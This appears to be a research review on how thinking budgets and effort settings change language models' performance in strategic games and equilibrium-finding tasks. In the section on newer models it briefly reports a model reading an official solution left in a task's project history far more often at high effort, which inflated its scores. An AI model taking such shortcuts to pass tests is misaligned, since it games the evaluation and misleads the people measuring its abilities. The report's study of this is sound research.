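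Thinking also seems to help a lot in games where a player must keep track of a changing situation. In the subset of *Sanzaru* where several actions must stay correct as the bomb changes, unlimited thinking raised success from 8.3 to 50.0 percent. Shadarevian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their betting games, using another model to rate the players' written reasoning. More planning ahead went with higher winnings in games where the best move depended on later events, and more reasoning about hidden cards went with higher winnings where private information mattered most. These are correlations, so better players may just write more of both.

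By contrast, more reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings in the games where it should have mattered most. One reason may be that each match was a single deal, so models had little chance to learn how their opponent played.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, also give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three such tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, worse in every pair on ToMATO, and worse in most pairs on HiToM, which asks what one person thinks another person believes. HiToM is the most similar of the three to the beauty contest, since both involve beliefs about beliefs. But the story determines the correct answer to a HiToM question, while a player in the beauty contest also has to guess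 how far real opponents will reason.

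## Changing the thinking budget and finding where it stops helping

Comparing a model with thinking on and off can show that thinking helps, but not how much thinking is worth using. That requires running the same model on the same games with several amounts of thinking. There are four common ways to vary the amount of thinking, and they change different things.

### What each control changes

Commercial models usually let users control thinking time through effort settings such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways developers build these settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and those of Inkling trained it with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token. These settings change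 how much the model tends to write, but they don't fix the number of tokens. The training also doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will give a better answer to a particular question.

The same label can also mean very different amounts of thinking in different models. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models asked questions to narrow down a set of Wikipedia abstracts. With eight abstracts and nominally equivalent settings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 446 tokens per game and Grok 4.6 wrote 5,054. Some tournaments also mix different ways of controlling thinking. *Poker Arena* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort, and used DeepSeek V3.1 without extended reasoning. Its results therefore compare combinations of model and setting.

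A hard token limit stops the reasoning at a fixed point and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Qwen3's thinking budget works this way. A model that isn't told the limit in advance may be halfway through a long method when it has to answer, so its score at 2,000 tokens can understate what it could do using a method that fits within that limit.

Forced continuation does the opposite by replacing the end marker with a word such as "Wait" when the model tries to stop thinking. The model then has to continue from text in which it seems to doubt its own conclusion, which it would not have written by itself. If accuracy falls, that shows the effect of pushing a model past its own stopping point. A model with a higher effort setting may behave quite differently.

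The last method is to sample several answers, then take a majority vote or ask the model to combine them. This doesn't change the individual chains of reasoning, so in a test of strategic depth, a vote can only return the depth that was already most common. Voting also distorts results in games where a player should randomise. If a model picks one of two actions 60 percent of the time, a majority of five answers picks it 68 percent of the time, and larger votes get closer to 100 percent.

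### Setting a budget and observing a length

Many claims about overthinking come from comparing long and short answers that a model wrote at the same setting. That comparison can make longer thinking look harmful when it actually helps, because hard games produce both longer reasoning and more errors. The numbers below are invented.

| Game | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens, 90% correct | 2,000 tokens, 95% correct |
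| Hard | 6,000 tokens, 40% correct | 12,000 tokens, 55% correct |

Higher effort helps in both games, but across the four cells, the correlation between length and accuracy is about −0.72, so someone who saw only the finished transcripts might wrongly conclude that the model should think less.

Both parts of this problem occur in real games. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models played equilibrium-style strategies less often as games became more complex, though the decline was much smaller for the reasoning model gpt-oss. Models also write more when a game is harder to read. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim, for example by retelling them as a story. Under most disguises, models used substantially more tokens per move, but the quality of their moves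 changed little. They probably used the extra tokens to work out which game they were playing.

Reasoning length isn't a dependable measure of difficulty either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes work in which reasoning grew longer as problems became more complex, then shrank on the most complex ones, even though the models had tokens left. The survey also cites evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

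Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret. In two-player no-limit poker, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra at 439 with about 13,300 tokens per turn, Claude Fable 5.1 at 379 with about 18,700, and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 377 with about 13,100. Gemini cost 1.4 cents per turn, compared with 26 cents for Fable. These figures help someone choose a model, but we can't infer from them whether Fable would play better or worse with less thinking.

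A single model can also reverse a correlation. In the Wikipedia game, models that wrote more before their first question tended to split the abstracts more evenly, with a correlation of 0.69 across six models. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 296 tokens and asked the worst first question. Without it, the correlation across the other five was −0.49.

### Judging 121 board games

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models to judge games that nobody had played yet. They used 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. They calculated the first player's expected payoff from each model's estimates of who would win. The payoff runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. About 20 people also judged each game.

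The researchers then varied the effort level of o3 and GPT-5, two models from 2025. This changed how close the models' judgments came to the payoffs under optimal play, but hardly changed how well they fitted human judgments. The table shows three of the games in which GPT-5's answers differed most between low and high effort. The last column is this report's own calculation from the rules.

| Game | Low | Medium | High | People | Correct value |
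|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 board, three in a row wins, first player only diagonally | −0.63 | −0.21 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 10×10 board, same rules | −0.74 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3×3 board, three in a row wins, second player starts with two pieces | −0.61 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 0 or more |

In the first two games, the first player can force a win by taking a central square and then the next square along whichever diagonal the opponent has left open. That gives them two ways to complete the line, and the opponent can block only one. GPT-5 got this badly wrong at low effort and right or nearly right at high effort.

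In the third game, by contrast, GPT-5's judgement became less accurate at high effort. The first player can always avoid losing by taking the centre, whichever two squares the opponent takes, but GPT-5 judged the game a certain loss.

The high-effort figures need some caution because each probably comes from a single answer. Every confidence interval in that column has zero width, even around unusual values such as 0.86, and twenty separate answers would be unlikely to agree so exactly. The researchers also chose these games because the differences were large. In other games, such as one where two in a row wins, GPT-5 gave the same correct judgment at every level, so thinking beyond low effort did not help.

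More thinking brought these models closer to optimal play but did not make them better at predicting novices. Doing well in a beauty contest against students requires predicting how novices will play, so a larger thinking budget may not help there, even if it improves the model's analysis.

### Matrix games, chess, negotiation and poker

The newest matrix-game evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which tested six models from 2026 in a version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and the row player wants to match. The row player earns k if they match on Top and Left, 2 if they match on Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. The column player earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. In equilibrium, the row player picks Top half the time whatever k is, because only the column player's payoffs determine that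 mix.

With reasoning on, all six models picked Top more often as k rose. At k = 8 they picked it 95 to 99.7 percent of the time, about as often as people did in an earlier experiment. Top is the best reply to a random opponent, with an average payoff of 4.5 compared with 1.5 for Bottom. A column player who expects Top picks Right, and a row player who expects Right picks Bottom. The models' choice of Top therefore fits one or two steps of reasoning, but not three.

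Top may have been a reasonable choice. At k = 8, it has a higher expected payoff than Bottom if the column player picks Left more than 12.5 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Luna picked Left 23 percent of the time in that role.

Foster could switch reasoning off in three of the models. Without reasoning, their answers depended heavily on irrelevant details. Gemma 4 31B picked the first-listed action 78 percent of the time, and Nemotron 3.5 picked an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. With reasoning on, the order of the actions mattered mainly when the payoffs left a model indifferent between them. Reasoning removed much of the arbitrary behaviour but did not bring the models to equilibrium.

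*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit in chess. Raising o4-mini from low to medium reasoning effort cut its serious blunders from 11.2 to 4.2 percent of moves and increased the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 10.8 to 19.5 percent. Across o1, o3, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, scores against an opponent that moved at random rose by up to 15 points from low to medium effort and up to 20 points from low to high.

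OpenAI's models also timed out more often at higher effort. Kolasani and colleagues left those games out of the results against the random player, which could make high effort look better than it is if the hardest positions take the longest. Showing the model moves proposed by other copies helped less than letting it think longer. When o4-mini at medium effort chose a move after seeing proposals from three low-effort copies, it did slightly better than on its own, but with five copies it did slightly worse.

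*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the best comparison of all three effort levels in a two-player game. A buyer who knows the true demand for a product bargains with a seller who doesn't, and every round of delay reduces the value of the deal. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 240 negotiations at each level.

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to agreement | 2.95 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
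| Share of possible value captured, before the cost of delay | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Share of possible value captured, after the cost of delay | 70.7% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Buyer's share of the gains | 41.4% | 37.9% | 36.5% |

More reasoning effort helped only by bringing earlier agreement, which reduced the losses from delay. The improvement from low to medium effort was statistically significant, but the further improvement from medium to high was not. The change in how the two sides divided the gains was also not significant. Both sides changed effort together, so the experiment can't show whether a negotiator who thinks longer than its opponent gets a better deal.

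This study also shows why comparing models can't replace comparing thinking budgets within one model. Across nine models, the strongest group took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75), but GPT-5.2 took fewer rounds when it thought more.

In poker, extra thinking at the highest effort settings has brought little measurable improvement. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports results in big blinds (the standard opening bet) per 100 hands. GPT-5.3 lost 16 ± 3 at extra-high effort and 18.2 ± 3.9 at high effort, a gap of 2.2 that is well within the error. A more precise comparison would be expensive. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort cost about $0.30 per hand in *PokerSkill* (2026), or about $1,500 for 5,000 hands, the minimum used in each test. The small gains in the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues are consistent with this limited improvement.

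Raising effort from low to medium therefore seems to help more than raising it further, at least in chess and negotiation. But these experiments measured judgments, moves and payoffs rather than strategic depth. A model could improve on all these measures by making fewer arithmetic mistakes while reasoning at the same depth.

### The evidence on overthinking

The best-known evidence that too much thinking can hurt comes from mathematics and science questions. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used forced continuation on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 82.2 to 87.3 percent accuracy on grade-school mathematics as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. When the researchers kept adding "Wait" until its reasoning averaged 15,980 tokens, accuracy fell to 70.3 percent.

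They explain the rise and fall with a simple model. Suppose a model's answers spread around a typical value that lies a distance d from the correct one. Let V be the variance of the answers plus a constant for how close an answer must be to earn a reward. The expected reward is then proportional to

V^(−1/2) × exp(−d² / 2V)

which is highest when V = d². If the typical answer is wrong, more spread helps at first, because some answers land near the correct one by luck. If the typical answer is already right, any extra spread hurts. The researchers did find that answers became more varied as they added "Wait". If the same thing happens in games, a longer budget could scatter a model's answers over more levels instead of making them all deeper. A rise in the average depth wouldn't reveal the difference, but the counts at each level would.

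In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test on two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They cut off or extended the models' reasoning to reach budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They report that on 60 competition mathematics problems, R1 lost correct answers more often than it gained them beyond about 7,000 tokens.

That 7,000-token figure is unreliable because the counts behind it are impossible as described. Each count is supposed to cover every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises. But the number of lost answers grows from 31 when counting starts at 1,000 tokens to 83 when it starts at 16,000, where no changes remain to count. The count from 1,000 tokens also implies a net gain of 111 correct answers on 60 problems.

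The effect on accuracy is much milder. R1 scored 50.2 percent at 6,000 tokens, 53.8 at 8,000, 55.8 at 12,000 and 54.9 at 16,000. The last drop, 0.9 points, is about half a problem out of 60, so the scores fit a plateau after 12,000 tokens as well as a decline.

To check that forced continuation hadn't caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 cases in which R1 wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to continue. Accuracy was also lower for longer chains in these cases. But hard problems produce long chains, so comparing observed lengths can show a decline even when thinking helps.

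Their results by difficulty are more useful. On a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest. They also read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong. In about two-thirds, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one case, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 to correct for possible double-counting.

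If lengthening a single chain stops helping, splitting the same tokens among several shorter chains might work better. Ghosal and colleagues report that dividing 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a vote raised accuracy by up to 22 percent over a single extended chain. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent benefit. The table shows the percentage of 30 competition problems solved with 24,000 thinking tokens in total.

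| Use of the tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 66.7 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Three chains and a vote | 63.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Answer, feedback and revision | 60.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Three chains and a combined answer | 80.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these gaps amount to three problems or fewer. Voting beat the single chain for only one of the three models. Asking the model to combine its answers did best or tied for best for all three, even though the extra call left each chain only 6,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 under voting.

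### Whether newer models still overthink

All the models in these overthinking experiments are small by current standards and date from 2025. Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on mathematics, science and software tasks. They varied the effort setting and let each model stop on its own. At higher effort, the models often solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort.

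On 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. This is weak evidence of overthinking, because a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen more than half the time if the two settings were equally good. Sun and colleagues ran a separate set of tasks four times and found that such reversals occurred about as often as they would expect by chance.

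There is stronger evidence that extra thinking can be wasted than that it can make results worse. On easy tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks it solved either way, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. The same could happen in a negotiation or any other game with many turns, so researchers should count tokens over the whole game, not just per move.

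Higher effort can also change what a model does. Some of the software tasks came with a project history that contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted web access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent. In a game test with web access, higher effort might make a model more likely to look up the equilibrium.

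The strongest models of December 2026 may still overthink when someone forces them to keep reasoning, but outsiders can't easily test this. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic return only summaries of the reasoning, so a researcher can't remove the end marker and add "Wait". Researchers can still compare the highest effort setting with the one below it, and the evidence so far doesn't show that the highest setting does worse.

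### How extra thinking could hurt in a game

A model can overthink a game in at least one way that it can't overthink a mathematics problem. The right depth is exactly one step beyond the opponent's, so a model can reason correctly and still go too far. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent chooses 60. The best reply is 58, which pays 82 including the bonus. A model that takes one more step chooses 56, misses the bonus and gets 56, which is less than the 60 it would have got by stopping one step too early and choosing 60.

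Nobody has shown that a larger budget makes this mistake more common, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, reasoning one step too few. An easy test would be to run the told condition at several effort levels and record whether each answer is too shallow or too deep.

Doubting a correct answer may also do more harm in games than in mathematics, where a careful check can settle the matter. In a game, a player can always ask whether the opponent has thought of the same thing. Reasoning about matching pennies has no natural stopping point, because Top leads to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left back to Top. If a model follows this circle, its answer depends on where its reasoning ends, and a bigger budget changes the answer without improving it. The models that Foster tested mostly settled on Top, so they seem to have stopped early. Jia and colleagues, however, found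 repeated doubt in DeepSeek-R1's longest reasoning chains.

In the third mechanism, a model that reasons for longer is more likely to hit a token or time limit before it answers, so its score can fall for a reason unrelated to strategy. If this explains a fall in the score, the valid-response rate will also fall, while accuracy among completed answers may hold steady or rise.

### A procedure for finding the useful budget

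The aim is to find the cheapest setting beyond which more thinking brings no gain that matters.

1. Choose a game in which each depth has its own correct action, and tell the model the opponent's level so that a program can score every answer. Test shallow and deep targets separately, since harder problems probably need larger budgets.
2. Change only one control. Keep the model version, prompt and temperature the same, and set the overall output limit well above the longest chain you expect.
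3. Ask the same questions at every setting, including thinking off if the model allows it. With independent answers, about 200 per setting will usually detect a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. Detecting a rise from 80 to 85 percent takes about 900.
4. Record the tokens used, the cost, the valid-response rate and how often the model reached the limit. If tokens barely rise from one setting to the next, the experiment hasn't tested more thinking.
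5. Record how far each answer was above or below the correct depth, along with its payoff. Accuracy alone can't separate overshooting from stopping early.
6. Run one setting twice. The number of correct answers that change between identical runs shows how many gains and losses to expect by chance.
7. Plot the results against cost. *Game Arena* (2026) does this for different models in chess, poker and Werewolf, and marks those that no cheaper model matches. Do the same for the settings of one model, and pick the cheapest one within a margin of the best that you fixed in advance, such as two percentage points.
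8. Check the chosen setting on new questions, because the highest point on a noisy curve is often partly luck.
9. Spend the same number of tokens on several shorter chains and compare. If they do just as well, the gain didn't depend on longer reasoning.

Someone who wants good moves rather than a measurement can start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check shows the first answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues found that this did at least as well as always using the highest effort, and usually cost less. Doing at least as well is almost guaranteed, because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. The method needs a reliable check. A program can confirm the best reply to a known strategy, but it can't confirm a guess about strangers in a beauty contest until they have played.

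## Testing whether stronger models find more accurate equilibria

A model's payoff depends on its opponent, so a model that earns more is not necessarily closer to equilibrium. Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium directly, as the amount the players could gain by switching to best responses. It is simplest to calculate in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

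### Working out exploitability

The table shows the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game. The column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

A is this table, p is the row player's probabilities, and q is the column player's. The row player's average payoff is pAq overall. Aq lists that average for each row against q, and pA lists it for each column when the row player uses p.

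exploitability = [max(Aq) − pAq] + [pAq − min(pA)]

The first bracket is the row player's possible gain, and the second is the column player's.

If a model proposes that the players always choose Top and Left, the row player gets 2 and can't do better. The column player loses 2 but could win 1 by switching to Right, a gain of 3. If the model mistakes the game for ordinary matching pennies and proposes 50 percent for every action, the row player's average payoff is 0.25. The row player could raise it to 0.5 by always choosing Top, and the column player could lower it to 0 by always choosing Right. At the equilibrium, with Top and Left at 40 percent each, each player's two actions give the same average payoff, so neither player can gain by switching.

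| Proposed strategies | Row's possible gain | Column's possible gain | Exploitability | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Top, always Left | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Top 50%, Left 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Top 40%, Left 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the scale of Nie and colleagues, who divide exploitability by twice the range of payoffs (here 2 × 3). *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) instead averages the two gains rather than adding them, which would give 0.25 for the 50–50 answer. Scores from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to the same scale.

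Nie and colleagues count a scaled score below 0.10 as a success. This threshold is fairly lenient, since the 50–50 answer would pass even though every probability in it is wrong.

### Why an answer key is a worse test

*TMGBench* (2024) scored models on 144 types of 2 by 2 game by whether they inferred the Nash equilibrium. This scoring treats near misses and large errors the same. In the game above, an answer of 45 percent Top and 40 percent Left has an exploitability of only 0.1, but it would be marked wrong, just like "always Top, always Left".

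Answer keys also cause trouble when a game has several equilibria. Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, measured how far models' choices were from one selected equilibrium, and picked the mixed one whenever there were several. Suppose two players each win 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but the mixed equilibrium is 50–50, so "always A" would get the worst possible score. Its exploitability is zero. (Outside zero-sum games, the researcher adds up each player's gain from their own payoffs.)

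The answer key may also be wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the equilibrium bluffing rate in their benchmark from 0.340 to two-thirds. A program can compute exploitability from the payoffs and the proposed strategies, without an answer key.

A model can still get a perfect score without working out the equilibrium. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a 2026 model that picks from a list of options without writing any reasoning, on random 3 by 3 games. In games where the opponent's choice mattered, Jev picked the equilibrium action 77 to 93 percent of the time when that action also had the highest average payoff, but only 28 to 37 percent of the time when a different action did, about the same as picking at random. Jev was replying as if its opponent chose at random, which takes one step of reasoning.

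Yang and colleagues then split the task into two questions. They first asked Jev to predict the opponent's action, then included its prediction in the second question. Accuracy in the misleading games rose from 33 to 94 percent. This procedure takes only two steps, but a third of those games needed three rounds of reasoning about the opponent to solve fully. Finding an equilibrium therefore doesn't show how many steps a model took, even in an unfamiliar game.

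### A 9-billion-parameter model on anonymous tables

In May 2026, Nie and colleagues filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9 and asked Qwen3.5-9B for both players' probabilities. The model had to reply in JSON, which left little room for written reasoning. For each game size, it answered 50 games four times each, and a game counted as solved if the best of its four answers scored below 0.10.

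The researchers then trained copies of the model only on 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 games, using correct answers from a solver. The table shows the percentage of games solved, including by two simple rules. One is maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome and which GPT-o1 often followed. The other gives every action equal probability.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
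| Before training, best of four | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After training, best of four | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 | 50 | 32 |
| After training, first answer only | 100 | 84 | 49 | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| Best worst case | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Equal probabilities | 18 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Before training, the same model had perfect accuracy on named textbook games, but on the 5 by 5 tables it did no better than a player who gives every action the same probability. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success on 2 by 2 games from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that it was recalling textbook answers rather than computing equilibria.

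That is probably right for this model, but the games differ in more than name, since textbook games tend to have small, tidy payoffs and simple equilibria. A cleaner test would present the same payoffs with and without the familiar name.

Larger tables also change the kind of problem a model has to solve. In small games it can often succeed by finding one good row and one good column, but in larger ones it nearly always has to mix several with the right probabilities. If the payoffs in an n by n zero-sum game are random and have no ties, the chance of an equilibrium without mixing is (n!)²/(2n−1)!, which is 67 percent for 2 by 2 games, 30 percent for 3 by 3 and 4 percent for 5 by 5.

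The study's headline result is a rise from 2 to 61 percent on 5 by 5 games, but the 61 percent depends on choosing the best of four answers. That requires computing the exploitability of each answer, and anyone who can do that could solve the game directly with linear programming. The first-answer figure of 33 percent is a better guide to what a user would get, and it is barely above the 28 percent for the best-worst-case rule. On 6 by 6 games, the rule does better. With only 50 games per size, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points, so these results don't show that a single answer from the trained model beats the rule on tables of 5 by 5 or more.

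On smaller tables, the model's first answers beat the rule, so training clearly taught it something. Nie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns and rescaled the payoffs, and the model's scores changed by only 0.02 to 0.05 on average. This shows that the model was not relying on the position of the numbers, although both simple rules would pass this check too. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did about as well after the same training, solving 61 percent of 5 by 5 games when allowed four answers and 36 percent when allowed one.

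A second training method rewarded the model for low exploitability without showing it correct answers. The model averaged 37 percent on 5 by 5 games with four answers and 21 percent with one. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 58, 40 and 14 percent, so a single run is not a reliable measure of the method.

Learning to solve small zero-sum payoff tables may not help with other games. Caiata and colleagues trained 49 models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, on one of 15 games at a time and tested each on the others. The pair of games explained 77 percent of the variation in how much training on one helped or harmed performance on the other, while the choice of model explained 3 percent.

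### Small games hidden in large tables

The trained models almost always failed on 12 by 12 games. To test whether they were losing track of the numbers in the longer prompts, Nie and colleagues added irrelevant text to 3 by 3 games until the prompts were as long as those for 12 by 12 games, at 798 tokens. The success rate stayed at 83 percent, compared with 7 percent on real 12 by 12 games.

They also hid 3 by 3 games inside larger tables:

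1. They added rows in which every payoff was below the lowest number in the original game. The row player should never choose these.
2. They added columns that, in the original rows, paid the row player more than any original column did. Once the column player rules out the new rows, these columns are bad choices too.
3. What remains is the original 3 by 3 game, with the same equilibrium.

The comparison used the same 3 by 3 games, placed in the corner of otherwise random tables where the extra rows and columns do matter. The table shows the percentage of games solved, counting the best of four answers.

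| Table | Trained on answers, 12×12 | Trained on answers, 20×20 | Trained on exploitability, 12×12 | Trained on exploitability, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 game with useless rows and columns | 100 | 98 | 90 | 76 |
| 3×3 game in a random table | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully random | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A model that can solve the first kind of table can evidently read 144 payoffs and write 24 probabilities, so length alone doesn't explain why it fails on random tables of the same size. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to a combination of "strategic depth" and the difficulty of writing out a long mixed strategy.

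The hidden game can be solved with two rounds of elimination and a small calculation. In a random 12 by 12 game, a player may be unable to eliminate any actions and have to balance many at once. The experiment suggests that this balancing is the hard part. It doesn't measure how many best-reply steps the model can handle, so "strategic depth" here doesn't refer to that number.

It doesn't show that the trained models carried out the elimination, either. The useless rows stand out because all their numbers are low, so a model could learn to skip them without thinking about the opponent. The best-worst-case rule would also do well on the hidden games, because it never picks an added row or column. It makes the same choices there as on the originals, where it succeeded 74 percent of the time. The added payoffs also widen the payoff range, which makes the 0.10 threshold easier to meet.

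Further training showed that models failed at large games even when their output was readable. Models trained on tables from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 solved 62 percent of 7 by 7 games, but none of their answers to 12 by 12 games were readable. Models trained to write out their working first gave readable answers to 93 percent of the 12 by 12 games but still solved only 4 percent of them.

Bigger tables can be easier on this measure. When Nie and colleagues drew the payoffs from a bell curve instead, giving every action equal probability solved 33 percent of the 8 by 8 games and all of the 20 by 20 games. With that many random payoffs, each row has nearly the same average, so the choice of row hardly matters. A chart of accuracy by table size should also show the accuracy of these simple rules.

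### Why the 32-billion-parameter result says little about size

Qwen3-32B solved about 1 percent of the games, fewer than the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, but only 8 percent of its answers were in the required format. If these valid answers were spread evenly, the chance of at least one valid answer in four attempts would be 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28 percent, so a model with this format rate would have failed most of the test even if all its valid answers were correct.

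The few readable answers may also be unrepresentative, for example if the model gave them mainly when it skipped its usual reasoning. Qwen3 is also an older generation than Qwen3.5, so the models differ in more than size. Nie and colleagues decline to treat the result as a test of reasoning. A fair comparison would let both models reason freely and then convert their final answers to the required format.

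### Stronger models in 2026

No published study appears to have measured the exploitability of the strongest reasoning-trained models of 2026 on anonymous zero-sum payoff tables of increasing size, with long thinking on and off, so it is unknown whether the gap between named and anonymous games has closed. Several related experiments suggest that the results for Qwen3.5-9B are a poor guide to how these models would perform.

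Shadarevian and colleagues provide the closest evidence on new games. They computed equilibria for 27 of their newly generated betting games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (confidence interval −0.24 to 0.28), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1 percent of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra, from the September 2026 group, chose an action that lost nothing against equilibrium play.

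Earning the equilibrium payoff against an equilibrium player is easier than playing an equilibrium strategy. In the 2 by 2 game above, a row player who always picks Top earns 0.2 against the equilibrium column player, the same as one who mixes correctly. But an opponent who noticed could switch to Right and hold the row player to −1.

The frontier models did have this weakness. Shadarevian and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium calls for mixing, and no model mixed as the equilibrium does. The resulting losses would be small in these games. If an opponent exploited only those decisions, GPT-6 Astra would lose roughly 0.02 chips per deal, compared with an average of 0.06 for the top group and 0.13 for the weakest. These figures come mainly from easier games because the researchers could not solve most of the hardest ones, where the models differed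 most.

Foster found a similar gap between computing an equilibrium and playing it. In the unnamed matching-pennies game, the models mostly settled on one action. Yet in a random sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4 31B, all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B, and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 as the column player contained a calculation of the equilibrium mix, followed by a reason to pick one action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it should be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to choose something.

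Longer reasoning doesn't fix this. In a separate task, Foster gave the models the exact probabilities to use. With reasoning on, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely action in every reply where the probabilities were unequal. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 percentage points with reasoning off to 18.4 with it on.

Giving the models a random number generator cut the average error in that task to between 1 and 3 points for all six models. They didn't always use it in the game, and Gemma drew a number in only 7 percent of decisions in the two versions with unequal prizes. Even with the generator available, an opponent who had studied past choices could earn 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster could not detect any such gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which used the generator in most decisions.

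Nie and colleagues asked for probabilities, which tests whether a model can work out an equilibrium, while Foster repeatedly asked for a single action, which tests whether the model plays one. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so researchers should word the question to match the ability they want to measure.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on payoff tables of up to 10 by 10, but they measured joint payoff rather than how accurately the models found equilibria. They told each model that it was playing a copy of itself and scored the pair's combined payoff, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 for the best joint outcome. Two players who defect in the prisoner's dilemma therefore score 0, even though they have found its only equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 0.77 and 1.00 at every size, including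 0.97 on 10 by 10 tables, so table size alone didn't seem to lower its performance much. The models also reported probabilities for their actions, which could be used to calculate exploitability.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tested models on the 121 unfamiliar board games that Collins and colleagues later used. It found that the payoff estimates of o1, an earlier reasoning model, were closer to optimal play than those of standard models, though still well short of perfect.

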